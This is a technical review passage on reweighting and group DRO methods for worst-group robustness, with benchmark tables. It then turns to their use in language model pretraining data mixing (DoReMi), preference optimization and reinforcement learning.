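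Averaging the weights of an ERM network and a separately trained group DRO network is riskier, because the two may store the same feature in different units, and the average can then perform worse than either. *You Only Debias Once* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training two sets of weights together. For each batch, it picks a random point on the line between them and trains the network at that point, with a fairness penalty that grows towards one end. After training, the user picks a point on the line to set the balance between accuracy and fairness.

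Training took an average of 36% longer than for a single model and used twice the memory, but the results were close to those of models trained separately for each compromise. Han and colleagues mainly measured fairness as equal rates of positive predictions, so their results do not show that the method works for worst-group accuracy.

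## Does reweighting help when the test data differ from the training data?

Reweighting can help when known groups appear in new proportions, as long as each group has enough training examples. It has worked much less well on data from sources outside the training set.

### What the worst group's loss guarantees

When the test data contain the training groups in new proportions, the overall error rate is at most that of the worst group. For example, a classifier with error rates of 4%, 6% and 10% on three groups has an error rate of at most 10% on any mixture of them, even if the mixture is not known in advance.

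The bound applies to each group's loss on new data. A network may have almost no loss on 56 memorized training images and still make many errors on similar new ones.

The data inside each group must also stay the same, although a weaker bound holds if they change a little. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the test distribution is within a distance ρ of some mixture of the training groups, then

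$$\text{test error}\le\text{worst group's error}+\rho$$

With ρ = 0.05, the limit in the example rises from 10% to 15%. For images from a new hospital or camera, ρ can be close to 1, because hardly any of them could have come from the old sources. The bound then allows an error rate of 100%. Wang and colleagues use a similar condition in *ProME* to extend a guarantee from the groups their program infers to the true groups.

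Reweighting cannot reduce ρ because the training set still contains the same images. A guarantee about a new domain therefore requires the further assumption that features that work in every training group also work in the new domain.

For example, suppose a network learns to detect tumours from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour. Giving more weight to the rare combinations of colour and diagnosis pushes the network to rely on cell structure, which probably indicates cancer in a third hospital too. But if both hospitals photograph tumours at a higher magnification, the network can rely on magnification instead, do well on every training group and fail at hospitals that don't do this.

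### Balancing the groups achieves most of the gain

When the groups are known, simple methods perform nearly as well as group DRO. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared seven methods on four data sets whose test groups all occur in training. For each method and data set, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

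Balanced sampling draws every group or class equally often. Subsampling discards examples until every group or class is the size of the smallest. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Balanced sampling of classes | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
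| Subsampling of classes | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Balanced sampling of groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling of groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the highest average, but its lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three data sets, it averages 81.3%, the same as balanced sampling of groups and slightly less than group subsampling's 82.2%.

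ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 79.7% here, compared with 47.8% for the best-tuned ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues. Against the stronger ERM baseline, group DRO gains only about 7 points on CelebA and under 2 on Waterbirds.

Group subsampling does well with very little data, keeping 5,548 of the 162,770 training images on CelebA. Across the four data sets, a typical pass through the training data took 5 minutes with subsampling, compared with 39 for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, but they ask whether the benchmarks are too easy if models can do well on them with so few training examples.

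They suggest that MultiNLI is different because its misleading clue is rare. Only 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so a classifier has to learn other features anyway. Equalizing the six groups by subsampling leaves 4% of the pairs, and losing the rest does more harm than the shortcut did. Group DRO can adjust the weights without discarding any pairs.

### Balancing classes can backfire

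Class balancing requires no group labels, but its benefit can disappear with long training. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained networks until the loss was close to zero, which took about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA. With balanced class sampling, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training on CelebA and CivilComments. Giving the rare class more weight in the loss had a similar effect. LaBonte and colleagues believe the networks overfitted the few examples of the rare group in the rare class. Well-tuned early stopping seemed to reduce the problem.

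Subsampling the larger class helps or hurts depending on which class contains the rare group. In CelebA, blond men belong to the smaller class, so all 1,387 of them stay in the data, and their share rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, the 184 landbirds on water belong to the larger class, so only about 56 remain. Worst-group accuracy improved on CelebA and fell on Waterbirds.

A compromise method discards some examples from the larger class, then samples both classes equally. It outperformed the other class-balancing methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments but did not beat subsampling on CelebA.

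### Learning a weight for every example

In *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) learn the weights instead of setting them by group or class. In each round, they train a network on the weighted examples, measure its worst-case loss on validation data, and adjust the weights to reduce that loss. The method also sets many weights to zero, which, like subsampling, removes examples the network would otherwise have to fit.

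With CVaR at level 0.8 and no group labels on the training data, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.7% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, both within one percentage point of group DRO's results. On CelebA, blond men's share of the total weight rose from under 1% to about 20%.

Although the title refers to out-of-distribution learning, both tests contain known groups in new proportions. Other experiments used images with a misleading clue whose link to the label changed in the test data. On one such data set, accuracy was 39.5% with ERM, 82.9% with learned weights, and 83.7% for a network trained without the misleading clue.

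The theory is less convincing. Its bound on the extra loss depends on the number of possible weightings and the size of the validation set, but not on the size of the network. If each training example can have only two weights and a tenth of the data is set aside for validation, the bound is more than three times the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

### Twelve data sets and four kinds of shift

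Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, divide an input into core features, which indicate the label, and attributes such as the background. For core features x_core and attribute *a*, the probability of label *y* is

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

The middle factor is the influence of the attribute, and the last is the frequency of the class. If a Waterbirds photograph is too blurred to show the bird, the first factor is 1, so the prediction depends only on the other two. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images, but a water background raises the probability of a waterbird to 85%, and a land background lowers it to 1.6%. Relying on the background misleads a classifier on the test images, where the background is unrelated to the type of bird.

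A spurious correlation distorts the middle factor in this way, as does attribute imbalance, where some attributes are rare in training. Class imbalance distorts the last factor. The fourth kind of shift involves attributes that never occur with a class in training.

The SubpopBench benchmark compares 20 methods on 12 data sets using more than 10,000 trained models. For each method, it tries 16 random combinations of settings and reruns the best one with three random seeds. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent on nine of the data sets when neither the training nor the validation data have attribute labels. Without these labels, Group DRO and last-layer retraining treat the classes as groups.

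| Data set | ERM | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7 | 74.7 | 75.8 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 68.3 | 73.7 |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 50.1 | 59.2 | 60.8 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 73.1 | 89.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6 | 67.4 | 67.1 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.1 | 63.8 |
| ImageNetBG (new backgrounds) | 76.8 | 76.4 | 74.4 |
| NICO++ (new combinations) | 35.0 | 31.1 | 38.0 |
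| Living17 (new subclasses) | 27.7 | 31.1 | 26.3 |
| Average of all 12 data sets | 59.9 | 64.5 | 66.2 |

Group DRO's average gain is 4.6 points, but it falls to 2.0 without CheXpert, where about nine-tenths of the images belong to one class. Yang and colleagues found consistent improvements for spurious correlations and class imbalance, but little improvement for attribute imbalance.

The last three data sets in the table test on unseen attributes. ImageNetBG changes the backgrounds, NICO++ leaves rare combinations of object and setting out of the training data, and Living17 tests on new subclasses of the training classes. Across these three, worst-group accuracy averaged 46.2% for group DRO and 46.5% for ERM. Giving the methods attribute labels produced almost no gain here either.

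### New domains

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight alternatives, including group DRO with the domains as groups. Their benchmark, DomainBed, has seven image data sets, each with several domains, such as photographs and sketches. Each experiment trains a model on all but one domain and tests it on the one left out. Under equal conditions, ERM's performance was state of the art.

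They also found that how a researcher chooses the final model can matter a great deal. The table shows group DRO's average accuracy in percent under three selection rules. Colored MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits in which the relationship between colour and label differs in each domain.

| Data used to choose the model | All seven data sets | Colored MNIST | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 65.5 | 52.0 | 67.8 |
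| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 61.8 | 32.2 | 66.8 |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.4 | 61.2 | 69.6 |

The choice of rule changes the average by 6.6 points, mostly because of Colored MNIST. On the other six data sets, the range is 2.8 points. The third rule gives the best results, but it requires examples from the test domain, which a developer preparing for an unknown domain does not have.

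*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes poor model selection partly to validation data that contain the same misleading correlation as the training data. A model that relies on the correlation then scores well in validation but fails in the new domain.

WILDS also includes new domains, such as satellite images from new years, where Seo and Han found no measurable gain from group DRO. In 2026, Delzer and Bender wrote that results from DomainBed, WILDS and later benchmarks were often mixed, and that ERM sometimes matched or beat specialized methods. Hard task mining in few-shot learning also had mixed results on image collections kept out of training.

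### Eight training images per group

Delzer and Bender tested the case where the groups are known but some are tiny. They built eight data sets of 1,000 images each, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. The smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images.

The eight data sets were two versions of each of four classification problems, one version with two rare groups and the other with one. In one problem, a network had to recognize smiles in photographs with a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling faces. In another, it had to detect breast cancer in tissue slides whose colouring differed between two hospitals. A ninth data set, with 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, had at least 93 training images per group.

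They first trained a network with ERM on each data set, then tried to correct it with five methods. They would normally have used group DRO from the start of training, but applied it after ERM so that every method began with the same network. Last-layer retraining used only 32 balanced training images for the small data sets, instead of the separate data its developers recommend.

The other three methods draw on explainable AI, which examines what a network's decisions depend on:

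- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the misleading clue and removes it from every image's features.
- **RR-ClArC** trains the network further, with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.
- **CFKD** alters images until the network changes its answer. If a teacher decides that the correct answer is still the same, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label.

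The table shows percentages averaged over the nine data sets. Every method that needs group labels uses the true ones. The test groups are the same as the training groups.

| Method | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 |

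Group DRO more than doubled worst-group accuracy. It beat last-layer retraining on seven of the nine data sets in worst-group accuracy, but on only five in average group accuracy. CFKD and RR-ClArC did better overall, but on one version of the cancer data neither improved average group accuracy, while group DRO raised it from 75.4% to 81.0%.

The late start probably limited group DRO, because on seven data sets the ERM network already classified every training image correctly, leaving little loss to reweight. Last-layer retraining had the same problem. Group DRO often needed several hundred passes through the data, while last-layer retraining usually needed only a few.

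CFKD had two advantages. It adds new images, which reweighting cannot do, and its teacher gave it information that the other methods did not have. Delzer and Bender used a network as the teacher in place of a human expert, and they trained that network on a version of the data with equally large groups. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### Automatic group labels and unreliable tuning

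Since group labels are rarely available, Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from a tool called SpRAy, which maps the image regions behind each decision and groups similar maps. The researchers usually had to draw the final group boundaries by hand and obtained usable labels for only five of the nine data sets. When the misleading clue was gender, SpRAy often grouped faces by background colour instead.

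On the five data sets, group DRO's worst-group accuracy averaged 51.2% with the true labels and 48.7% with the automatic ones, but the differences were much larger in some cases. On one version of the cancer data, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 38.6%, below the 42.1% without correction. On one version of the smile data, it rose from 4.8% to 40.8%, even though only 20% of the images that SpRAy assigned to one rare group belonged there.

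Chance can easily produce such reversals when a validation group contains only two images. A model with a true accuracy of 40% on that group gets both right 16% of the time. If 20 such models have independent results, at least one gets both right 97% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 80% makes at least one mistake 36% of the time.

Chance can affect a method's results more when the method has many settings. On one data set, P-ClArC worked best on the test images when applied at the network's sixth layer, but best on the validation images when applied at the first. RR-ClArC's results also varied widely with its settings. Delzer and Bender tuned little more than the L2 penalty for group DRO, and they think this helped make its results more consistent.

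### Validation data can change which method wins

The same problem affects much larger data sets if the validation score ignores the rare groups. Idrissi and colleagues repeated their comparison, choosing each model by average validation accuracy. In a separate test, they kept worst-group accuracy as the criterion but allowed only models with weak regularization. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent, averaged over the four data sets.

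| Method | Chosen by worst group | Chosen by average accuracy | Weak regularization only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 | 64.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 54.4 | 64.2 |
| Balanced sampling of classes | 76.2 | 63.1 | 69.7 |
| Balanced sampling of groups | 78.4 | 61.2 | 66.4 |
| Subsampling of groups | 78.8 | 68.4 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 70.2 |

Group DRO performs best only under the first rule, and group subsampling performs best under the other two. When models are selected by average accuracy, Just Train Twice does worse than ERM, and balancing classes works better than balancing groups. A published ranking may therefore not apply to a developer who has no group labels for validation.

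A better rule for selecting models can partly make up for missing attribute labels. Yang and colleagues compared selection rules on six data sets, measuring how far each rule's choice fell below the version of the model with the best worst-group test accuracy. Selecting by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points on average, and by as much as 30.9 on CheXpert. Selecting by worst-class accuracy, which requires no attribute labels, lowered it by only 1.8 points.

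Worst-class accuracy can still hide poor performance on a rare group within a large class. In the Waterbirds training data, landbirds on water make up 5% of landbirds. If validation data had the same proportions, a model could misclassify all of them and still get 95% of landbirds right.

### Conditions for a gain

Reweighting is most likely to help when every test group also occurs in training, with enough examples for both learning and validation. There is no fixed minimum number of examples. The 56 training images of waterbirds on land were enough for large gains, but those networks were pretrained on ImageNet, while Delzer and Bender's started from random parameters.

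The network must also have learned features that work for the rare groups. To separate the effect of the features from that of the final classifier, Yang and colleagues balanced the data for only one of them at a time. Balancing the classifier's data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlations and by 11.9 points under class imbalance. Under attribute imbalance, it had no effect, while balancing the data for the features added 1.1 points. With unseen attributes, both changes lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

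Better pretraining can supply features that reweighting cannot. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy improved consistently with larger and more varied sets of pretraining images. LaBonte and colleagues found that larger pretrained networks generally helped too, but only with suitable class balancing.

Across the models Yang and colleagues evaluated, higher worst-group accuracy also went with lower precision for the worst class, meaning that a smaller share of the model's predictions of that class were correct. In a system that screens chest X-rays, this could mean that more of the patients it declares healthy are actually ill.

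## How is hard-case weighting used in training large language models?

A language model trains on text from many sources, such as web pages, code and scientific papers. Its developers can't know what mix of these users will need, so they face subpopulation shift, with sources or topics as the groups. Researchers have applied hard-case weighting in pretraining (learning to predict the next word in a large body of text), in fine-tuning on labelled examples or human preferences, and in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In pretraining and reinforcement learning, simply choosing the hardest cases works badly.

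### Restaurant reviews among the news

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) showed that extra text can make a model worse. A model trained on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing each word from 32 equally likely ones. With a training mixture of 10% reviews and 90% news, perplexity on reviews rose to 43.

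Training on the worst individual sentences sharply raised perplexity, to above 80, because the worst sentences can be garbled text unlike anything a user would write. Oren and colleagues therefore used a clustering program to sort the sentences into ten topics, averaged the loss within each topic, and minimized the CVaR of those averages. They call this method topic CVaR.

Topics also differ in how predictable they are. News is harder to predict than reviews, so weighting by raw loss concentrated training almost entirely on news. The correction was to subtract the loss of a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. This resembles the regret approach to unavoidable losses, but uses a crude model in place of the best possible one.

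Suppose three topics make up 20%, 70% and 10% of the text and have corrected losses of 40, 30 and 60. At level 0.8, a topic can have at most five times its original weight. The rarest topic has the highest loss, so its weight rises from 10% to 50%. The topic with the next-highest loss, 40, gets the remaining 50%, and the most common topic gets none. In practice, Oren and colleagues gave every topic at least a tenth of its original weight and never went above level 0.8, because higher levels made the gradients unstable.

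Topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points with the 10% mixture. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data but resemble restaurant reviews. With only Yelp reviews in the training data, where no protection was needed, topic CVaR at level 0.8 raised perplexity by about 2 points.

### DoReMi keeps the weights and discards the model

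Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose a mixture of text sources for a much larger model. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Train a second model of the same size with group DRO, using its loss in excess of the reference model's. Record the average weight of each source over the whole run.
3. Use those averages as the sampling proportions for a large model, and train it in the ordinary way.

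The second step uses group DRO's exponential weight update with a step size of 1. It replaces the loss with each source's average excess loss per token (a word or part of one), with negative values set to zero. If one source's excess loss stays 0.02 above another's for 100 updates, its weight relative to the other's grows by a factor of about 7.4.

Xie and colleagues tested this on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. The table shows how some of the sources' shares changed.

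| Source | Default share | DoReMi share |
|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| GitHub | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| PubMed Central | 10.7% | 0.5% |
| ArXiv | 10.5% | 0.4% |

Two 280-million-parameter models set the training data mixture for an 8-billion-parameter model, using 8% of the compute needed to train the larger model. Compared with the default mixture, the new one raised the larger model's average accuracy on five language tests by 6.5 points and lowered perplexity on the worst source from about 5.5 to 4.3. The larger model matched the default mixture's accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000, which is often quoted as a 2.6-times speed-up.

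Perplexity fell on all 22 sources, including ArXiv, whose share had dropped by a factor of 29. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples to learn very predictable text and has little to learn from very unpredictable text, while training on text in between also helps it with other sources. The gain was smaller when they used the raw loss, which favours the hardest sources, instead of the excess loss.

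Some results in the DoReMi paper were less encouraging. Models with 1 billion parameters produced a worse mixture than those with 280 million, and gave the largest increase to a different collection of web pages. The 1-billion-parameter model trained with group DRO was worse than an ordinary one on every source. On a second collection with eight sources, one round of DoReMi did no better than giving each source an equal share. A second round, in which the reference model was trained on the first round's mixture, did as well as a mixture tuned on the test tasks.

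### Do the gains replicate?

DoReMi relies on the assumption that a data mixture that suits a small model also suits a large one. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a 2026 survey, calls this the implicit assumption of all methods that tune the mixture on a small model.

The least favourable test removed that difficulty by using models of one size, 160 million parameters. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained them on six combinations of sources from SlimPajama, another large text collection. The table shows perplexity averaged over the sources with equal weight.

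| Sources | Equal shares | Change with DoReMi |
|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, StackExchange | 16.5 | −0.3 |
| Books, StackExchange | 47.2 | −0.2 |
| ArXiv, Books, StackExchange | 35.1 | −0.4 |
| GitHub, C4 (web pages) | 36.0 | +5.3 |
| CommonCrawl (web pages), GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 |
| All seven sources | 26.4 | +0.7 |

DoReMi did slightly better than equal shares in three comparisons and much worse in two, despite needing two extra training runs. Both of the much worse results were on mixtures of code and web pages. Chen and colleagues point out that DoReMi's update treats training on one source as if it affected only that source. Their test doesn't directly contradict the original result, because it used far smaller models and measured average perplexity, while DoReMi aims to reduce the worst excess loss.

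*Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) compared two sets of DoReMi weights with the Pile's default mixture. Its percentages imply that one set lowered perplexity by about 2.5% and the other had almost no effect. A method that adjusted the mixture during the main training run lowered perplexity by 4.8%.

DoReMi did better in two tests from 2026. In *DataFlex* (2026), it lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's perplexity by about 5% compared with a fixed mixture. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, rose from 25.17% to 25.62%, but guessing gives 25%, so this gain is not evidence of improvement. In *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026), perplexity was 4.13 with equal shares and 3.30 with DoReMi, though a simpler rule based on current losses reached 3.10.

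Both papers report that DoReMi favours sources with plenty of data, which is odd for a method built on worst-group training. A small model can evidently find a better mixture in some cases. But nobody should expect 6.5 points or a 2.6-fold speed-up on a new collection, and any such method should have to beat a baseline of equal shares.

Theory is far behind these experiments. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that an efficient algorithm can come within a constant factor of the best worst-group loss even with arbitrary label errors, but only for a single artificial neuron.

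### Whose preferences count?

After pretraining, developers often train a model on pairs of responses that people have compared. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using the loss

$$\ell=-\log\sigma(\beta h),\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}$$

Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one. π is a response's probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how sensitive the loss is to h.

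If 90% of the preference comparisons come from one group of people, the average loss mostly reflects that group's preferences. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss. Its algorithm draws comparisons in proportion to group size and divides each loss by the group's share of the data, so the loss on a comparison from a group with a tenth of the data is multiplied by ten. It then raises the weights of groups with high losses exponentially, as in group DRO. The paper abbreviates the method to GRPO, which is also the abbreviation for group relative policy optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning method.

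In simulations with two groups that differed only in size, correcting for size brought much of the robust method's benefit. When the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, that correction did nothing, while the robust method still reduced the worst group's loss. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has little advantage when groups are balanced and similarly difficult.

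They also trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with the country named in the prompt and a squared loss in place of the DPO loss. Averaged over five runs, the robust version had lower worst-country loss and higher worst-country accuracy than ordinary preference training. The preferred response was always the country's most popular answer, so people who gave other answers had no influence.

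Including those people would create another problem. At the start of DPO training, h is zero and every group's loss is log 2, or 0.69. If a country's respondents are evenly split on every question, no model can get its average loss below 0.69. As other countries' losses fell, the robust method would move its weight to that country, where training cannot help.

### Why standard DRO hurt and a stabilized version helped

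In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to analyse messages between patients and clinicians. For each sentence, the model had to choose one of nine codes, such as giving information or sharing a decision, then choose a sub-code and quote the words that supported its choice. The codes were the groups, and the two most common made up more than 65% of the labels.

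The table shows F1 for codes followed by F1 for sub-codes. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the model finds. A perfect score is 100.

| Llama model size | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77.86 / 63.21 | 75.91 / 61.86 | 77.78 / 64.45 |
| 3 billion | 78.85 / 64.90 | 76.74 / 63.55 | 79.98 / 66.03 |
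| 8 billion | 78.61 / 66.52 | 76.94 / 64.31 | 79.77 / 66.80 |
| 70 billion | 79.24 / 67.78 | 80.02 / 68.68 | 81.47 / 69.30 |

With the 3-billion-parameter model, standard DRO lowered the two scores by 2.11 and 1.35 points, while STaR-DRO raised both by 1.13 points. Standard DRO did help the largest model.

Each processor handled only three examples at a time, so a group's loss in a batch could come from one sentence or none. Standard DRO uses these noisy losses directly. STaR-DRO instead keeps a running average of each group's loss and compares it with the average for the groups in the current batch. Its update can also reduce a group's weight q to exactly zero, which standard DRO's update cannot do.

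The biggest difference is how the weights affect training. STaR-DRO turns each one into a multiplier:

$$m=1+(U-1)\left[\max\left(0,\frac{Gq-1}{G-1}\right)\right]^{0.75}$$

G is the number of groups, and U is the largest multiplier allowed, which was between 10 and 30 in these experiments. A group with no more than an equal share of the weight gets a multiplier of 1.

Suppose a hard group has 90% of the weight and eight other groups have 1.25% each. If these weights multiplied the losses directly, an example from the hard group would count 72 times as much as one from any other group. With U = 10, the hard group's multiplier is 9.2 and every other group's is 1.

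Fodeh and colleagues' claim that this avoids down-weighting the easier groups is only partly true. The program divides the batch loss by the sum of the multipliers, so easy examples still lose influence when they share a batch with hard ones. But the imbalance can't exceed U, and a batch of only easy examples trains the model at full strength.

In the 3-billion-parameter version, removing only the bounded multiplier lowered the code score to 0.55 points below ordinary fine-tuning. Removing only the running average shrank the gains in both scores to about 0.1.

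Standard DRO met its own objective, lowering the average validation loss on rare codes from 0.313 to 0.286, almost the same as STaR-DRO's 0.285. On frequent codes, STaR-DRO had a loss of 0.309, compared with 0.332 for standard DRO. The stabilization therefore mainly helped the common groups that standard DRO had neglected.

These results come from one data set with 1,268 training sentences, and the score tables don't include variation between runs. Fodeh and colleagues say STaR-DRO improved both scores at all four model sizes, but the smallest model's code score fell slightly. They measured robustness by each group's validation loss, so the F1 gains don't show that accuracy improved on the worst-performing code.

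### Why reinforcement learning favours medium difficulty

In reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming problems, a model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If every attempt is wrong, the model has no right answer to learn from, whereas a labelled example provides one even when its loss is high.

Group-relative methods score each attempt at a problem by subtracting the average reward of all attempts at that problem from its own reward, and usually dividing by the standard deviation. If all the attempts are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

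If each attempt succeeds with probability p, eight independent attempts all succeed or all fail with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. The variance of a 0/1 reward is p(1 − p).

| Success rate | Reward variance | Chance that all eight attempts score alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 92% |
| 5% | 0.048 | 66% |
| 20% | 0.160 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.8% |
| 80% | 0.160 | 17% |
| 95% | 0.048 | 66% |

At a success rate of 5%, the model needs about 24 attempts for each problem that contributes to training, compared with about eight at 50%. Problems that the model nearly always solves waste just as many attempts.

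The variance also limits how much a problem can teach on average. The gradient of the success rate is the average of (R − p)∇log π over attempts, where R is the reward and π the probability of the attempt. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\|\nabla p\|\le\sqrt{p(1-p)}\cdot\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2}$$

The first factor is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and 0.22 at 5%. This is an upper limit, so a problem of medium difficulty can still have a small gradient.

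A rare success can carry a large weight. If one attempt in eight is right, dividing by the standard deviation gives it a score of 2.6, whereas each success scores 1 when four of the eight are right. Hard problems can therefore still contribute to training, but most of the computation spent on them produces no update.

Wen and colleagues use the same selection program for language models and robots, but with different targets. For language models, it predicts the success rate on each problem and picks the problems closest to a target, typically 50%. Given predictions of 2%, 30%, 55% and 90%, it would pick the 55% problem first and the 30% problem next. For robots, the target is the highest predicted loss in the pool, so the program picks the hardest tasks. Robot rewards are usually graded, so the policy can still learn from the better of two poor attempts.

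Prediction is useful here because each attempt involves a long chain of reasoning. Wen and colleagues report that their look-ahead version speeds up language model training.

Group DRO can conflict with this rule. Suppose a model solves 60% of algebra problems and 5% of geometry problems, and the problems within each subject are equally difficult. Group DRO then moves weight to geometry, where two-thirds of the problems produce no update. A developer could weight each subject by its results and still pick medium-difficulty problems within it, if it has any. Fodeh and colleagues propose extending STaR-DRO to reasoning and cite a 2026 preprint on reinforcement learning with group DRO.
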